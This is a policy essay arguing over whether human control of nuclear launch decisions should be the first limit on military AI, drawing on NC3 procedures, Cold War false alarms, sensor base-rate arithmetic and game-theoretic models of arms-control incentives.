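# Human control over nuclear weapons as a first limit on military AI

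## How a nuclear launch is decided and where machines take part

Human control over nuclear weapons is the principle that a person, not a machine, must decide whether to use them. Several of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed it in some form. The American and Chinese presidents did so together in November 2024. Some advocates of limits on military artificial intelligence would start with this one. How much protection the principle offers depends on how a launch works and which parts of it machines already perform.

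Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn of an attack and carry the leader's orders to the forces. The American version is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. US policy has given the president alone the authority to order nuclear use since 1948, according to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025). He may ask for advice and may ignore it. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but neither they nor Congress can overrule him.

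### Always and never

Any nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system must ensure that the weapons always fire when the leader orders it, even if an attack has already wrecked the capital and most of the radio links. It must also ensure that they never fire otherwise, whether through an accident, a forged message or a rogue officer. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls this the "always/never" requirement. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought it effectively impossible to satisfy both halves, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) repeats his judgement.

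Most measures that help prevent an unauthorized launch also make it harder to carry out a genuine order, and the reverse is true as well. A lock that stops a thief from using a warhead also stops a loyal crew that never receives the unlocking code. Spreading the power to launch among several crews keeps a force usable after some of them die, but it gives more people the chance to launch wrongly. American missile fields use a compromise. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. A crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys together, and two votes are enough to launch. One crew therefore cannot start a war by itself, but the missiles would still launch on a genuine order if the six officers in the other three crews refused it.

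Automation can help or hurt both the "always" and the "never" requirement. A machine that relays orders quickly and accurately helps ensure that the weapons always fire when ordered, and by removing some human error it may also help ensure that they never fire by mistake. But letting a machine act without a person's approval creates a new way for the weapons to fire when nobody meant them to.

### Why there is so little time

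The threat of a massive surprise missile attack shaped the American launch system. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that. Because an attacker knows where America's own ICBM silos are, a president who wants to be sure of using those missiles has to launch them after receiving warning of an attack but before it destroys them. Strategists call this launch under attack. In *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*, an interview for Princeton Alumni Weekly, the Princeton researcher Bruce Blair traced the protocol to the early 1960s and to these flight times. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) show that the option entered official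 war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

The US president can launch before an incoming attack lands, or can wait and retaliate afterward with whatever survives, which is called a second strike. American missile submarines at sea might well survive an attack on US territory, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. A state's second strike is secure if no first strike could prevent it, and a leader who trusts that theirs is secure has much less reason to hurry.

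Critics and defenders have long disputed whether to keep the prompt option. Critics point to the false alarms of the Cold War and argue that a president who could not launch in haste would have to wait for better information. Blair compared a president caught up in the protocol to the conductor of a runaway train, liable to be pushed into "retaliating" against nothing. Defenders answer that the president is free to delay, that he and his advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that having the choice to launch promptly or wait strengthens deterrence. Both sides accept that the president has little time to decide. In 2018 Congress ordered a study of ways to extend that time, which Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out.

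### One launch, from detection to firing

The sequence begins when infrared sensors on American satellites detect the heat from a ballistic missile's engines, almost as soon as they ignite. Ground stations process the data and send it to three places: the US-Canadian aerospace warning command (NORAD) in Colorado, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning crews at NORAD and STRATCOM study the data and tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way.

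Next, five large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain confirm that something is flying and estimate where it will land. They have a range of about 3,000 miles. Knight-Boyle estimates that they would first detect an ICBM roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missile came from.

The military pairs satellites with radar deliberately and calls the approach dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains the term as drawing on two independent sources that work on different physical principles. An infrared sensor can mistake other light or heat for a rocket, and a radar can mistake other objects for warheads, but the same glitch is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. If, to use invented figures, each kind of sensor gave a false alarm on one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both would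 do so on the same day only once in a million days. This calculation holds only if the causes are unrelated, and a fault in the software that combines the two streams, or an intruder in the network, could corrupt both together. Even when the sensors agree, neither can determine whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

How far the military itself trusts the warning is visible in a STRATCOM instruction of 2011, which Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines. Its drafters listed aurora, solar glare and interference among the things that a sensor must tell apart from a launch. They treated the rate of false reports as a setting that one can turn up or down, at a price in missed or late detections, and wrote that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles in a war zone the instruction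 accepts more false reports in return for speed. For an attack on the United States the standard is far stricter. (The document may since have been replaced, though Hayes thinks its main design still holds.)

While the crews assess, officers hold a conference call that brings in more and more senior people. General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that the call normally works its way up the ranks, but that in a massive surprise attack one of the senior commanders would probably bring in the president immediately. Aides would hurry him to a bunker, an aircraft or his motorcade. Some of his advisers might be unreachable. Once a launch order looks possible, the Pentagon centre convenes a formal decision conference.

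The president chooses from the "black book", a set of prepared strike plans in the briefcase that a military aide keeps near him at all times. President Carter found the original too dense to use in a hurry, and planners cut it down to what a later aide likened to a "Denny's breakfast menu". STRATCOM can also draw up a small new plan on the spot, but a large strike with new objectives would take too long to plan, in part because lawyers review each plan.

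The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, puts it at two to three minutes at best, after allowing for the time needed to establish that the attack is real. Radar confirmation uses up the first ten minutes of a missile's 30-minute flight. A 1975 RAND report, among the Archive's documents, gave about seven minutes from the president's decision until Minuteman missiles reached high altitude. If that figure still roughly holds, roughly 13 minutes remain to call the president, brief him on the attack and his options, and get his decision. Lewis's estimate therefore looks severe but not unreasonable. If a missile arrives in 15 minutes, the same calculation leaves eight minutes from its launch for everything from detection to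 the decision.

After choosing a plan, the president confirms his identity to the command centre by reading a code from a card known as the biscuit. This code does not unlock the weapons. The centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. The message contains the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews check it against a sealed card from their safe. ICBM crews then enter the plan's number, unlock the missiles and turn their keys, and the missiles can launch in as little as two minutes. Submarines need about 15 minutes according to Knight-Boyle, or 12 according to Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*. Once a missile is in flight, nobody can recall or disarm it.

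### Other nuclear-armed states

Russia has similarly little time to decide, because American ICBMs would also reach it in under 30 minutes. In an account now nearly two decades old, Blair (2007) described both countries' warning and command systems as geared to fire en masse before incoming missiles land, through a process so scripted that one could call it "going to war by checklist". India and Pakistan each place control under a designated command authority, and India's prime minister has a nuclear briefcase with dedicated satellite links. Because the two countries are neighbours, their missiles have much less distance to cover.

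There is little published detail on the remaining states and no minute-by-minute account like the American one, but their geography and choice of weapons allow some inferences. Britain, for example, keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so it has no silos to lose and no similar reason to fire within half an hour.

### What "in the loop" means, and what kind of machine

A human is in the loop when a machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the machine will act by itself unless a person stops it. If that person is dead, asleep or cut off, the launch goes ahead unless it required their approval. In a third arrangement, there is no human in either role, and nobody can intervene when the machine acts. An automated launch system that, once switched on, could fire with no further human decision falls into this last category. The Soviet Union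 reportedly built something close to one, called Perimeter.

Each of these terms describes a single step, so several can apply within one launch sequence. The term that fits a step can also change in a crisis. In peacetime, the 2011 instruction requires operators in the regional warning network to take two separate actions before a missile report goes out, to guard against mistakes. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one.

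The type of machine matters as much as where a person takes part in the process. For decades, nuclear forces have mostly used rule-based automation, in which engineers specify in advance what the system should do, such as sound an alarm if a sensor gives a certain reading. Horowitz and colleagues note that such systems are dependable in settings their designers foresaw but often perform badly in new ones. A great advantage of rule-based systems is that people can read the rules.

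Unlike rule-based automation, a machine learning system extracts its own patterns from large numbers of examples, and its builders often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. It can find things no one could have written a rule for, but an adversary can tamper with the examples it learns from or craft false data that it misidentifies with high confidence. Horowitz and colleagues judged in 2019 that the technique was too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, and expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt it slowly. Their assessment predates large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text and can summarise reports, draft options and recommend one of them. These abilities bring machines closer to the work of the conference, where until now people have interpreted the information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear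 Command, Control & Communications* (2025) accordingly separates "novel" AI from older automation, and predicts that the use of machine learning in NC3 will grow.

The American sequence, with the parts that machines and people play in it, looks like this:

| Step | Time | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Almost at once | Sense the heat, process and relay the data | Monitor |
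| First assessment | Within minutes | Combine data and raise alerts | Judge whether the attack is real |
| Radar confirmation | About 10 minutes after launch | Track missiles, estimate impact points | Compare with satellite data |
| Conference and options | Whatever time remains | Carry voice and data | Brief and advise |
| Launch decision (the step the rule protects) | 2–3 minutes to just under 10 | No part in the choice | The president chooses |
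| Authentication and transmission | About 1 minute to send | Encrypt and broadcast | Check the president's code, issue the order |
| Firing | 2 minutes for ICBMs, 12–15 for submarines | Set targets, guide the missiles | Verify the order, turn the keys |

Some official wording goes beyond that one row. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision, which would cover much of the table. In its narrow form, though, the rule doesn't limit automation in the warning before the decision or the firing after it.

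Many officials and scholars want a commitment that a person will always make the launch decision, because warnings can be wrong and someone has to be able to doubt them. Some argue that limits on military AI should start here, with the one case on which rival governments might agree. A few strategists disagree, arguing that if an attack could kill the leader or leave no time to decide, the threat of retaliation may be believable only if a machine can carry it out. Some governments already keep the decision in human hands and say so publicly, but still refuse to make a binding commitment.

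## The case for leaving the launch decision to people

Advocates' reasons for human control vary considerably in strength. Some concern faults in current machines, which engineers may one day fix, while others would apply even to a machine that never misread a signal.

### A launch that nobody can undo

When automation fails in an airliner or a power station, investigators can study the wreckage and engineers can correct the fault before it causes more deaths. Nobody could recall a mistaken nuclear launch, and it would probably provoke nuclear retaliation, so there might be no chance to correct the system afterward.

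That a launch cannot be undone is a reason for extreme caution, but not yet a reason to prefer a person, since a president's mistake would be as permanent as a computer's. It most directly supports waiting. A leader who waits during a real attack loses weapons he could have fired, but launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) estimated that if a Russian strike destroyed all 450 of the ICBMs the United States then had, American submarines would still carry about 1,050 warheads.

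Waiting is riskier for a state with fewer or more exposed weapons. Horowitz and colleagues reported that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, because they doubted that their early-warning systems would detect a sudden disarming strike. Even where waiting is plainly right, engineers could program a machine to wait. So putting a person in charge makes a wrong launch less likely only if people catch errors that machines miss. The best evidence that they do comes from the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

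### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's warning centre in Colorado showed a full-scale Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. Wright notes that the attack matched the pattern officers had trained for, with missiles heading for command centres, bomber bases and silos. It also appeared on screens at the Pentagon, its alternate command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, so a local fault seemed unlikely. At least ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

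The missiles were part of a simulated attack that NORAD was using to test its computers, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live displays. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Many accounts, including Wright's, say that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that version a distortion. The system automatically sent such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as *False Alarm*, a memorandum to President Carter, explained.

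Officers doubted the warning because the radar stations they checked with had detected no missiles, and because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. Later evidence has cast doubt on the well-known story that Carter's national security adviser was a minute away from telephoning the president, which comes second-hand from a colleague's memoir. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests of this kind but did not get the money. The Comptroller General's report to Congress, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, blamed poor management and inadequate computers for the system's overall shortcomings.

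*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reconstructs what happened the following June. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but the duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed ICBMs. A little later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

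All of this came from one 46-cent integrated circuit in the equipment that carried messages from NORAD to the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD continuously sent a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty circuit changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were transmitting.

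Within minutes, officers at every command post concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers differed between posts and did not follow the pattern of a real attack. Three days later, NORAD ran the same configuration again to find the fault, and the false warning recurred. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that some bomber crews started their engines again.

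In the best-known case, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the Soviet bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new set of satellites, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. According to his account in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, a siren sounded, and a red screen showed the word "launch" and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the wording changed to "missile strike".

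No one had launched a missile. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, the main American missile field in Montana and the sun had lined up at that moment. High clouds had probably reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the satellite had measured only a flash. If the screen had shown the word "flash", the interpretation would have been left to Petrov.

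He reported a malfunction because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he doubted the satellites. The ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Even so, he was far from certain, and later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

Popular accounts that say Petrov saved the world probably overstate his role. He could not launch anything, and three higher command centres, the last of them the General Staff, would also have assessed the alarm. Soviet forces at the time planned to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, not on a satellite's warning. Petrov did keep a false report from going up the chain of command with an officer's endorsement, at a very tense moment and without knowing what his superiors would do with it.

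How well do these cases support human judgement? In June 1980, the officers' main reasons for doubt were comparisons that a computer could also make, and NORAD afterward installed software to check that each message matched the data behind it. Petrov's reasoning is harder to automate, since it rested on a view of what an enemy would want. A programmer could have written a rule to ignore small attacks, but somebody would have had to think of it in advance, and an enemy who learned of the rule could have exploited it. (Petrov's view might also have been wrong. A few missiles aimed at the leadership are one way to open a war.)

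Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly and only people could order any further action. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, assured Carter that "human safeguards" would hold. Scott Sagan thought such confidence was misplaced and argued that the same faults might have had worse results if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

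### How much an alarm proves

American warning officers routinely dealt with ambiguous signals. Between January 1979 and June 1980, they held 3,703 conferences on events that posed no threat and 147 on signals that might have, by Hart and Goldwater's count. They brought in more senior people only four times, and never the president.

When real attacks are extremely rare, even a good sensor produces mostly false alarms. An illustration with invented figures shows why. Suppose that the chance of an attack in the period watched is 1 in 100,000, that a sensor detects 99% of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the periods without one. Over ten million such periods there would be 100 attacks, of which the sensor would catch 99. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Of some 10,100 alarms in all, about 1% would therefore mean an attack. In general, if *p* is the chance of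 attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If a second sensor had the same rates as the first but independent errors, both would give an alarm for about 98 real attacks and only 10 false ones. Counting only these joint alarms raises the share that are real to 91%. This is why the United States checks satellite warnings against radar. But if the second sensor repeats every error of the first, the share stays at about 1%, and even a small overlap in their errors lowers it sharply from 91%.

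| Invented case, over ten million periods | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two sensors with unrelated errors | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two sensors, where one in ten of the first one's false alarms also sets off the second | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| One sensor with a hundredth of the false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| The original sensor in a crisis, with a 1 in 100 chance of attack | 99,000 | 9,900 | 91% |

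In 1979 displays at four command posts showed the same attack, but all four drew on the same corrupted data, so their agreement was little more evidence than a single display would have been. The radar stations, a separate source of information, detected no attack.

The calculation weighs against launching on an alarm alone, whether a person or a computer decides. A computer would do the arithmetic better than a frightened president. But an alarm that means almost nothing in a quiet week is probably real in a grave crisis, so the result depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm, and no instrument measures that.

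### No record of real attacks

Engineers need examples to train and test a learning system, and they have them for missile launches because states often test missiles and sensors record the flights. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. A system could also compare a suspicious heat signal with those of known launches, or recognise a failing sensor by its odd readings. Tools like these may well reduce the number of false alarms that reach senior officers.

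Detecting a missile launch does not establish that a nuclear war has begun or is about to. Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on what reliably signals an imminent nuclear first strike. Intelligence agencies can watch forces mobilise, but a country preparing to strike first may look just like one that fears a first strike and is preparing to launch under attack. The country's leader may not have decided yet whether to strike. A learning system could detect unusual activity, but it would have no past cases from which to learn that the activity meant an attack.

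Designers could fill the gap with simulated attacks, but they would then be training the machine on their own assumptions. The Soviet Union had a related problem with VRYAN, a program the KGB developed to track the balance of forces so that leaders would know when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that fitted the leaders' fear of an American first strike, and its output then strengthened that fear. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the leaders, many of them trained as engineers, may have found its numbers especially convincing.

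Presidents, like AI systems, have never had to decide how to answer a nuclear attack. A leader facing that choice would rely on general knowledge of politics, the rival's leaders and recent events. Language models now learn from a broad record of the same kind, so it would be rash to claim that only people can reason about a rival's intentions.

Testing is the harder problem, because nobody knows how to stage even one fully realistic trial. Even 1,000 realistic trials without an error would show with 95% confidence only that the machine fails less than about three times in 1,000.

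### Unfamiliar conditions and deception

In war, any system is likely to meet conditions its designers did not foresee. In 2007 a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel systems and some communications as they crossed the international date line. Horowitz and colleagues think error-free software is unrealistic outside extremely narrow uses. They mention the space shuttle as an exception, but its code had only about 500,000 lines, compared with more than 20 million for the F-35 fighter, and NASA needed teams of engineers to remove the errors.

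An enemy would try to cause errors by hacking ordinary software or feeding false data to a learned system. Training a system on examples of such data gives it some protection, but in 2019 Horowitz and colleagues knew of no full solution. A nuclear-armed rival would have little reason to fake its own attack, since that would invite retaliation, but it would have good reason to hide a real one. A terrorist group or a third state might want to cause a false alarm.

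A person who knows only what the machine displays can be misled by its errors. People help when they can check the evidence another way, as officers did in 1979 when they checked with the radar stations. People also differ from one another, so a trick that fools one officer may not fool the next, while every copy of a program has the same weakness.

### Reactions too fast to stop

Engineers call a system tightly coupled when one event sets off the next with little time or opportunity for anyone to step in. Automation tends to tighten the coupling, and two rival systems could become coupled to each other. Suppose two states each link early warning directly to the readiness of their forces. A false signal puts the first state's missiles on alert. The second state's sensors detect this and raise its own alert, which the first state's sensors detect in turn. Every reading after the false signal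 is correct, but if launch were automatic too, a few more rounds could start a war before any official had worked out what caused it.

Part of this chain existed in 1980. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with one of their own, and an official would not rule it out. He hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already written to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In June 1980, people stood the American bombers down before the Soviet Union could respond that way.

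*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a split among scholars over how automation would affect a crisis. Some fear escalation too fast for people to control, while others expect earlier and more accurate warning to give leaders more time. Either could happen, depending on which steps are automated. If software assesses a warning three minutes sooner, a president has three more minutes to decide whether to launch, unless that decision is automated too. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), adds that speed may also endanger human oversight of the plans a leader would choose from.

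Designers could build a delay into an automated launch system to give people time to discover a mistake. The delay would help only if somebody were watching and had the power to stop the launch.

### Someone to answer for it

A nuclear strike could kill millions of people. Many think that someone must answer for such an act, and that this person should have understood what was happening and been able to refuse. Engineers can repair a machine or switch it off, but punishing it or voting it out of office makes little sense.

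The leader who switched the system on is responsible for taking the risk, but he would have chosen a policy, perhaps years earlier, without knowing the circumstances in which it would kill. The engineers, the people who supplied the data and the officers who maintained the system would each bear some of the blame, and each could point to the others. Something like this happened after the false alarms. Forden and colleagues report that Petrov believed investigators tried to make him a scapegoat because they did not want to admit that the satellites had flaws. Sagan similarly complained that American officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than their own organisation.

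Accountability matters mostly before a nuclear war, since there might be no court or electorate left afterward. A president who knows that the deaths will be his doing has a strong reason to hesitate, and the officers below him have a duty to refuse an illegal order. An automated launch system would remove both checks. It also matters who has the right to decide. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI should be used throughout nuclear command, control and communications and will greatly improve early warning, but that "pressing the button" must stay with the president.

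### If machines judged better than people

People are not very reliable either. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, was not sure how much better he felt about a human making the final decision if that human was a stressed president with five minutes to choose, or a colonel left in charge because everyone above him was dead.

The record of false alarms is also weaker evidence for human judgement than it seems. People caused some of the false alarms by testing software on live computers and relying on satellites that could mistake sunlight for a missile. On 3 June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Another officer in Petrov's position who thought the odds were even might have reported an attack. The record could hardly include the worst failures, because a nuclear war might have left few historians to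 write about it, so it is weak evidence of how often people would fail.

Some distrust of machines may be prejudice. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better, and lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after a mistake. In survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, the British public thought automated nuclear threats were more likely than human-controlled ones to lead to accidental use, but Members of Parliament did not.

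AI is improving quickly, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit already plans software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data, according to Agahi. If a machine could assess warnings more accurately than any officer, in war as well as in peace, brittleness would largely cease to be an argument for human control, because a machine that still failed in strange conditions would not be more accurate where it mattered. If machines also launched by mistake less often than people, the irreversibility of a launch would become a reason to prefer the machine.

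Two systems reacting to each other could still escalate, even if each interpreted the other's actions correctly. The problem of responsibility would also remain, although someone who cared only about the expected number of deaths might accept it in return for a large enough gain in safety. Because data is lacking, no one could show that the machine was better even if it were, and a government would have to take this largely on trust.

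Even a perfectly accurate warning system cannot determine how the president should respond to an attack. If it reports that missiles will land in 12 minutes, the president must still choose whether to fire at once, wait, answer with a few weapons or not answer at all, knowing that retaliation could kill millions of people who had no say in the attack. A programmer who writes the response into the software makes that choice in advance, without knowing what the president would know.

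## The case for starting limits on military AI with nuclear weapons

Advocates of starting limits on military AI with nuclear weapons argue that a wrong launch would do more harm than any other mistake a military machine could make. They also expect rivals to accept this limit more readily than any other. Someone who agrees that people should stay in charge of a launch could still think that limits should begin elsewhere, since armies already use AI to find targets and steer drones, while no government has announced a plan to let a learning system decide on nuclear war.

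In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) of the Center for a New American Security urged Washington to seek an agreement on human control with the other nuclear powers. Britain and France had already joined the United States in a 2022 statement on the subject, and Depp and Scharre hoped that Russia and China would follow. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) call nuclear command "the clearest red line". The first of their five proposals is a binding ban on AI control of nuclear weapons, and they would also ban or tightly constrain AI advice on nuclear strategy. After the American and Chinese presidents endorsed human control in November 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote that a nuclear agreement would be "far easier"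 to reach than one on other autonomous weapons.

### What makes a limit achievable

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the present. It concludes that success depends on how much states want a limit and on whether they can make it work. States want a limit when a weapon seems horrible or destabilising and has little military value. A limit is workable when it is clear, when states can comply and can tell whether others do, and when only a few states need to agree. In the cases studied, fear that an enemy would respond in kind mattered a great deal, and legal form mattered little.

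They did not say which use of AI should come first, but the launch decision meets most of their criteria unusually well. Nuclear weapons themselves do not. They are more horrible than chemical weapons, yet states value them too much to give them up. A rule on human control leaves every warhead in place and forbids only one way of deciding to fire it. Most nuclear-armed states would lose little by this. A president whose submarines will survive an attack can afford to wait, so a computer that answered in seconds would save time he does not need. (A government that fears losing its second strike may see more value in automation.)

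Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but many more can build an armed drone. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with AI or uncrewed capabilities, from nine countries including Estonia, Iran, Turkey and Ukraine. Much of the underlying technology comes from civilian companies and laboratories, which makes its spread hard to stop.

This limit is also fairly easy to state. Scharre and Lamberth point out that "no AI" is a much vaguer rule than "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI. A rule that a person must make the launch decision avoids this problem, since it applies equally to a language model and to a relay circuit from the 1980s. However, the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the boundary between nuclear command and wider military systems as blurred, more so in some countries than in others.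 The rule is therefore simplest when it covers only the decision. If it also covers the information behind the decision, somebody has to settle questions such as whether an officer may give the president an algorithm's recommendation to strike, which Depp and Scharre ask about American policy.

States also need to be able to keep a rule under pressure. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany held back from bombing cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A similar mistake by an aircrew could not break a rule on who decides a nuclear launch, because only a government can build an automated launch system. However, Depp and Scharre worry about "creeping automation", in which a state automates one step after another without ever deciding to automate the whole process.

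The rule is also easier to adopt now, because militaries give up a weapon more readily before they rely on it, and nuclear forces do not yet rely on AI to make launch decisions. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that in mid-2021, when he worked at the White House, he suggested a promise not to use AI for nuclear decision-making. He said defence officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do that. He also said the promise got into the 2022 nuclear policy review almost because those officials had bigger disputes over other issues.

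Finally, the nuclear field has its own norms and diplomats. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, treat the "nuclear taboo" as a rare case in which norms helped to restrain states even against enemies that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, though they add that the taboo may be weakening. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a search that found several hundred works published since 2022, most of which express wariness about AI in nuclear operations. The diplomatic channels are in worse condition than the norms. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

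The launch decision fails the verification criterion. Scharre and Lamberth use AI in nuclear command as their example of a restriction that a rival probably could not observe. As an easy first step, they instead chose in 2023 an agreement on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Other navies can watch what a ship does. The lack of any way to watch a launch procedure matters more if states would be tempted to cheat.

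### Three possible sets of incentives

Suppose two states, A and B, must each either leave a military decision to people ("restrain") or hand it to a machine ("automate"). The numbers below rank the four possible outcomes for A, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). B's ranking mirrors A's. The names are standard in game theory.

| Outcome | Harmony | Assurance | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 3 |
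| Only B automates | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A automates | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Both automate | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In a harmony game, A should show restraint no matter what B does. If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 2 by automating. If B automates, A gets 3 by restraining and 1 by automating. A therefore loses nothing by pledging restraint, but the pledge changes little because A would have restrained anyway. Nobody needs to verify it either, since neither state has a reason to cheat.

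In assurance, A should do whatever it expects B to do. Restraint is better if B restrains (4 against 3) and worse if B automates (1 against 2). Both states like mutual restraint best, but each may automate out of fear that the other will. If the numbers measure how much A values each outcome, and *p* is the probability A gives to B's restraint, then A's expected payoffs are

restrain: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

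automate: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is the better choice for A when *p* is above one half. If a believable promise from B raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6, A switches from automation to restraint, even though its interests have not changed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A should automate regardless of what B does, because A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 1 if B automates. B reasons the same way, so both automate and get 2 each when they could have had 3. A pledge alone fails because if A believes that B will keep its word, A gains by breaking its own.

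An agreement of this kind can hold only if something changes the payoffs. Suppose B catches cheating with probability *q* and can then impose a penalty of *c*. Automating now brings A an expected 4 − *qc* if B restrains and 2 − *qc* if B automates, so restraint is better for A in both cases once *qc* exceeds 1. If B has a one in ten chance of catching A, the penalty must be more than 10, which is over three times what mutual restraint is worth to A. Repetition can also help. If B restrains until it sees A automate and then automates for good, A gains 1 now by cheating and loses 1 in every later round. A then does better by restraining if it cares more about all the later rounds together than about the present one. Scharre and Lamberth found this fear of reprisal behind most lasting restraint in war, and it also depends on B noticing the cheating.

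Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each nation might do best to insist that its adversaries keep human control of their forces, because fully autonomous systems could be more dangerous than enemy officers. But in all three games, A does better when B shows restraint. The suggestion explains why a government would want such a promise from its rivals, but it doesn't show whether that government would keep its own.

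They also report the political scientist Angelo Codevilla's objection that arms control is futile because it cannot change conflicting interests. The objection is fair for an unenforced pledge in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is much weaker in an assurance game, where the states want the same outcome and lack only confidence in each other.

### Launch decisions and battlefield weapons

For a state with a secure second strike, the launch decision looks like a harmony game. An automated launch system would add a new risk of accidental war and little extra deterrence. If a rival built one, copying it would not protect anybody from the rival's errors, and would add a second machine that could start a war by mistake. The conclusion holds even if a rival's unreliable machine is just as frightening as one's own, because it requires only that a state be better off without an automated system both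 when its rival has none (4 over 2) and when its rival has one (3 over 1).

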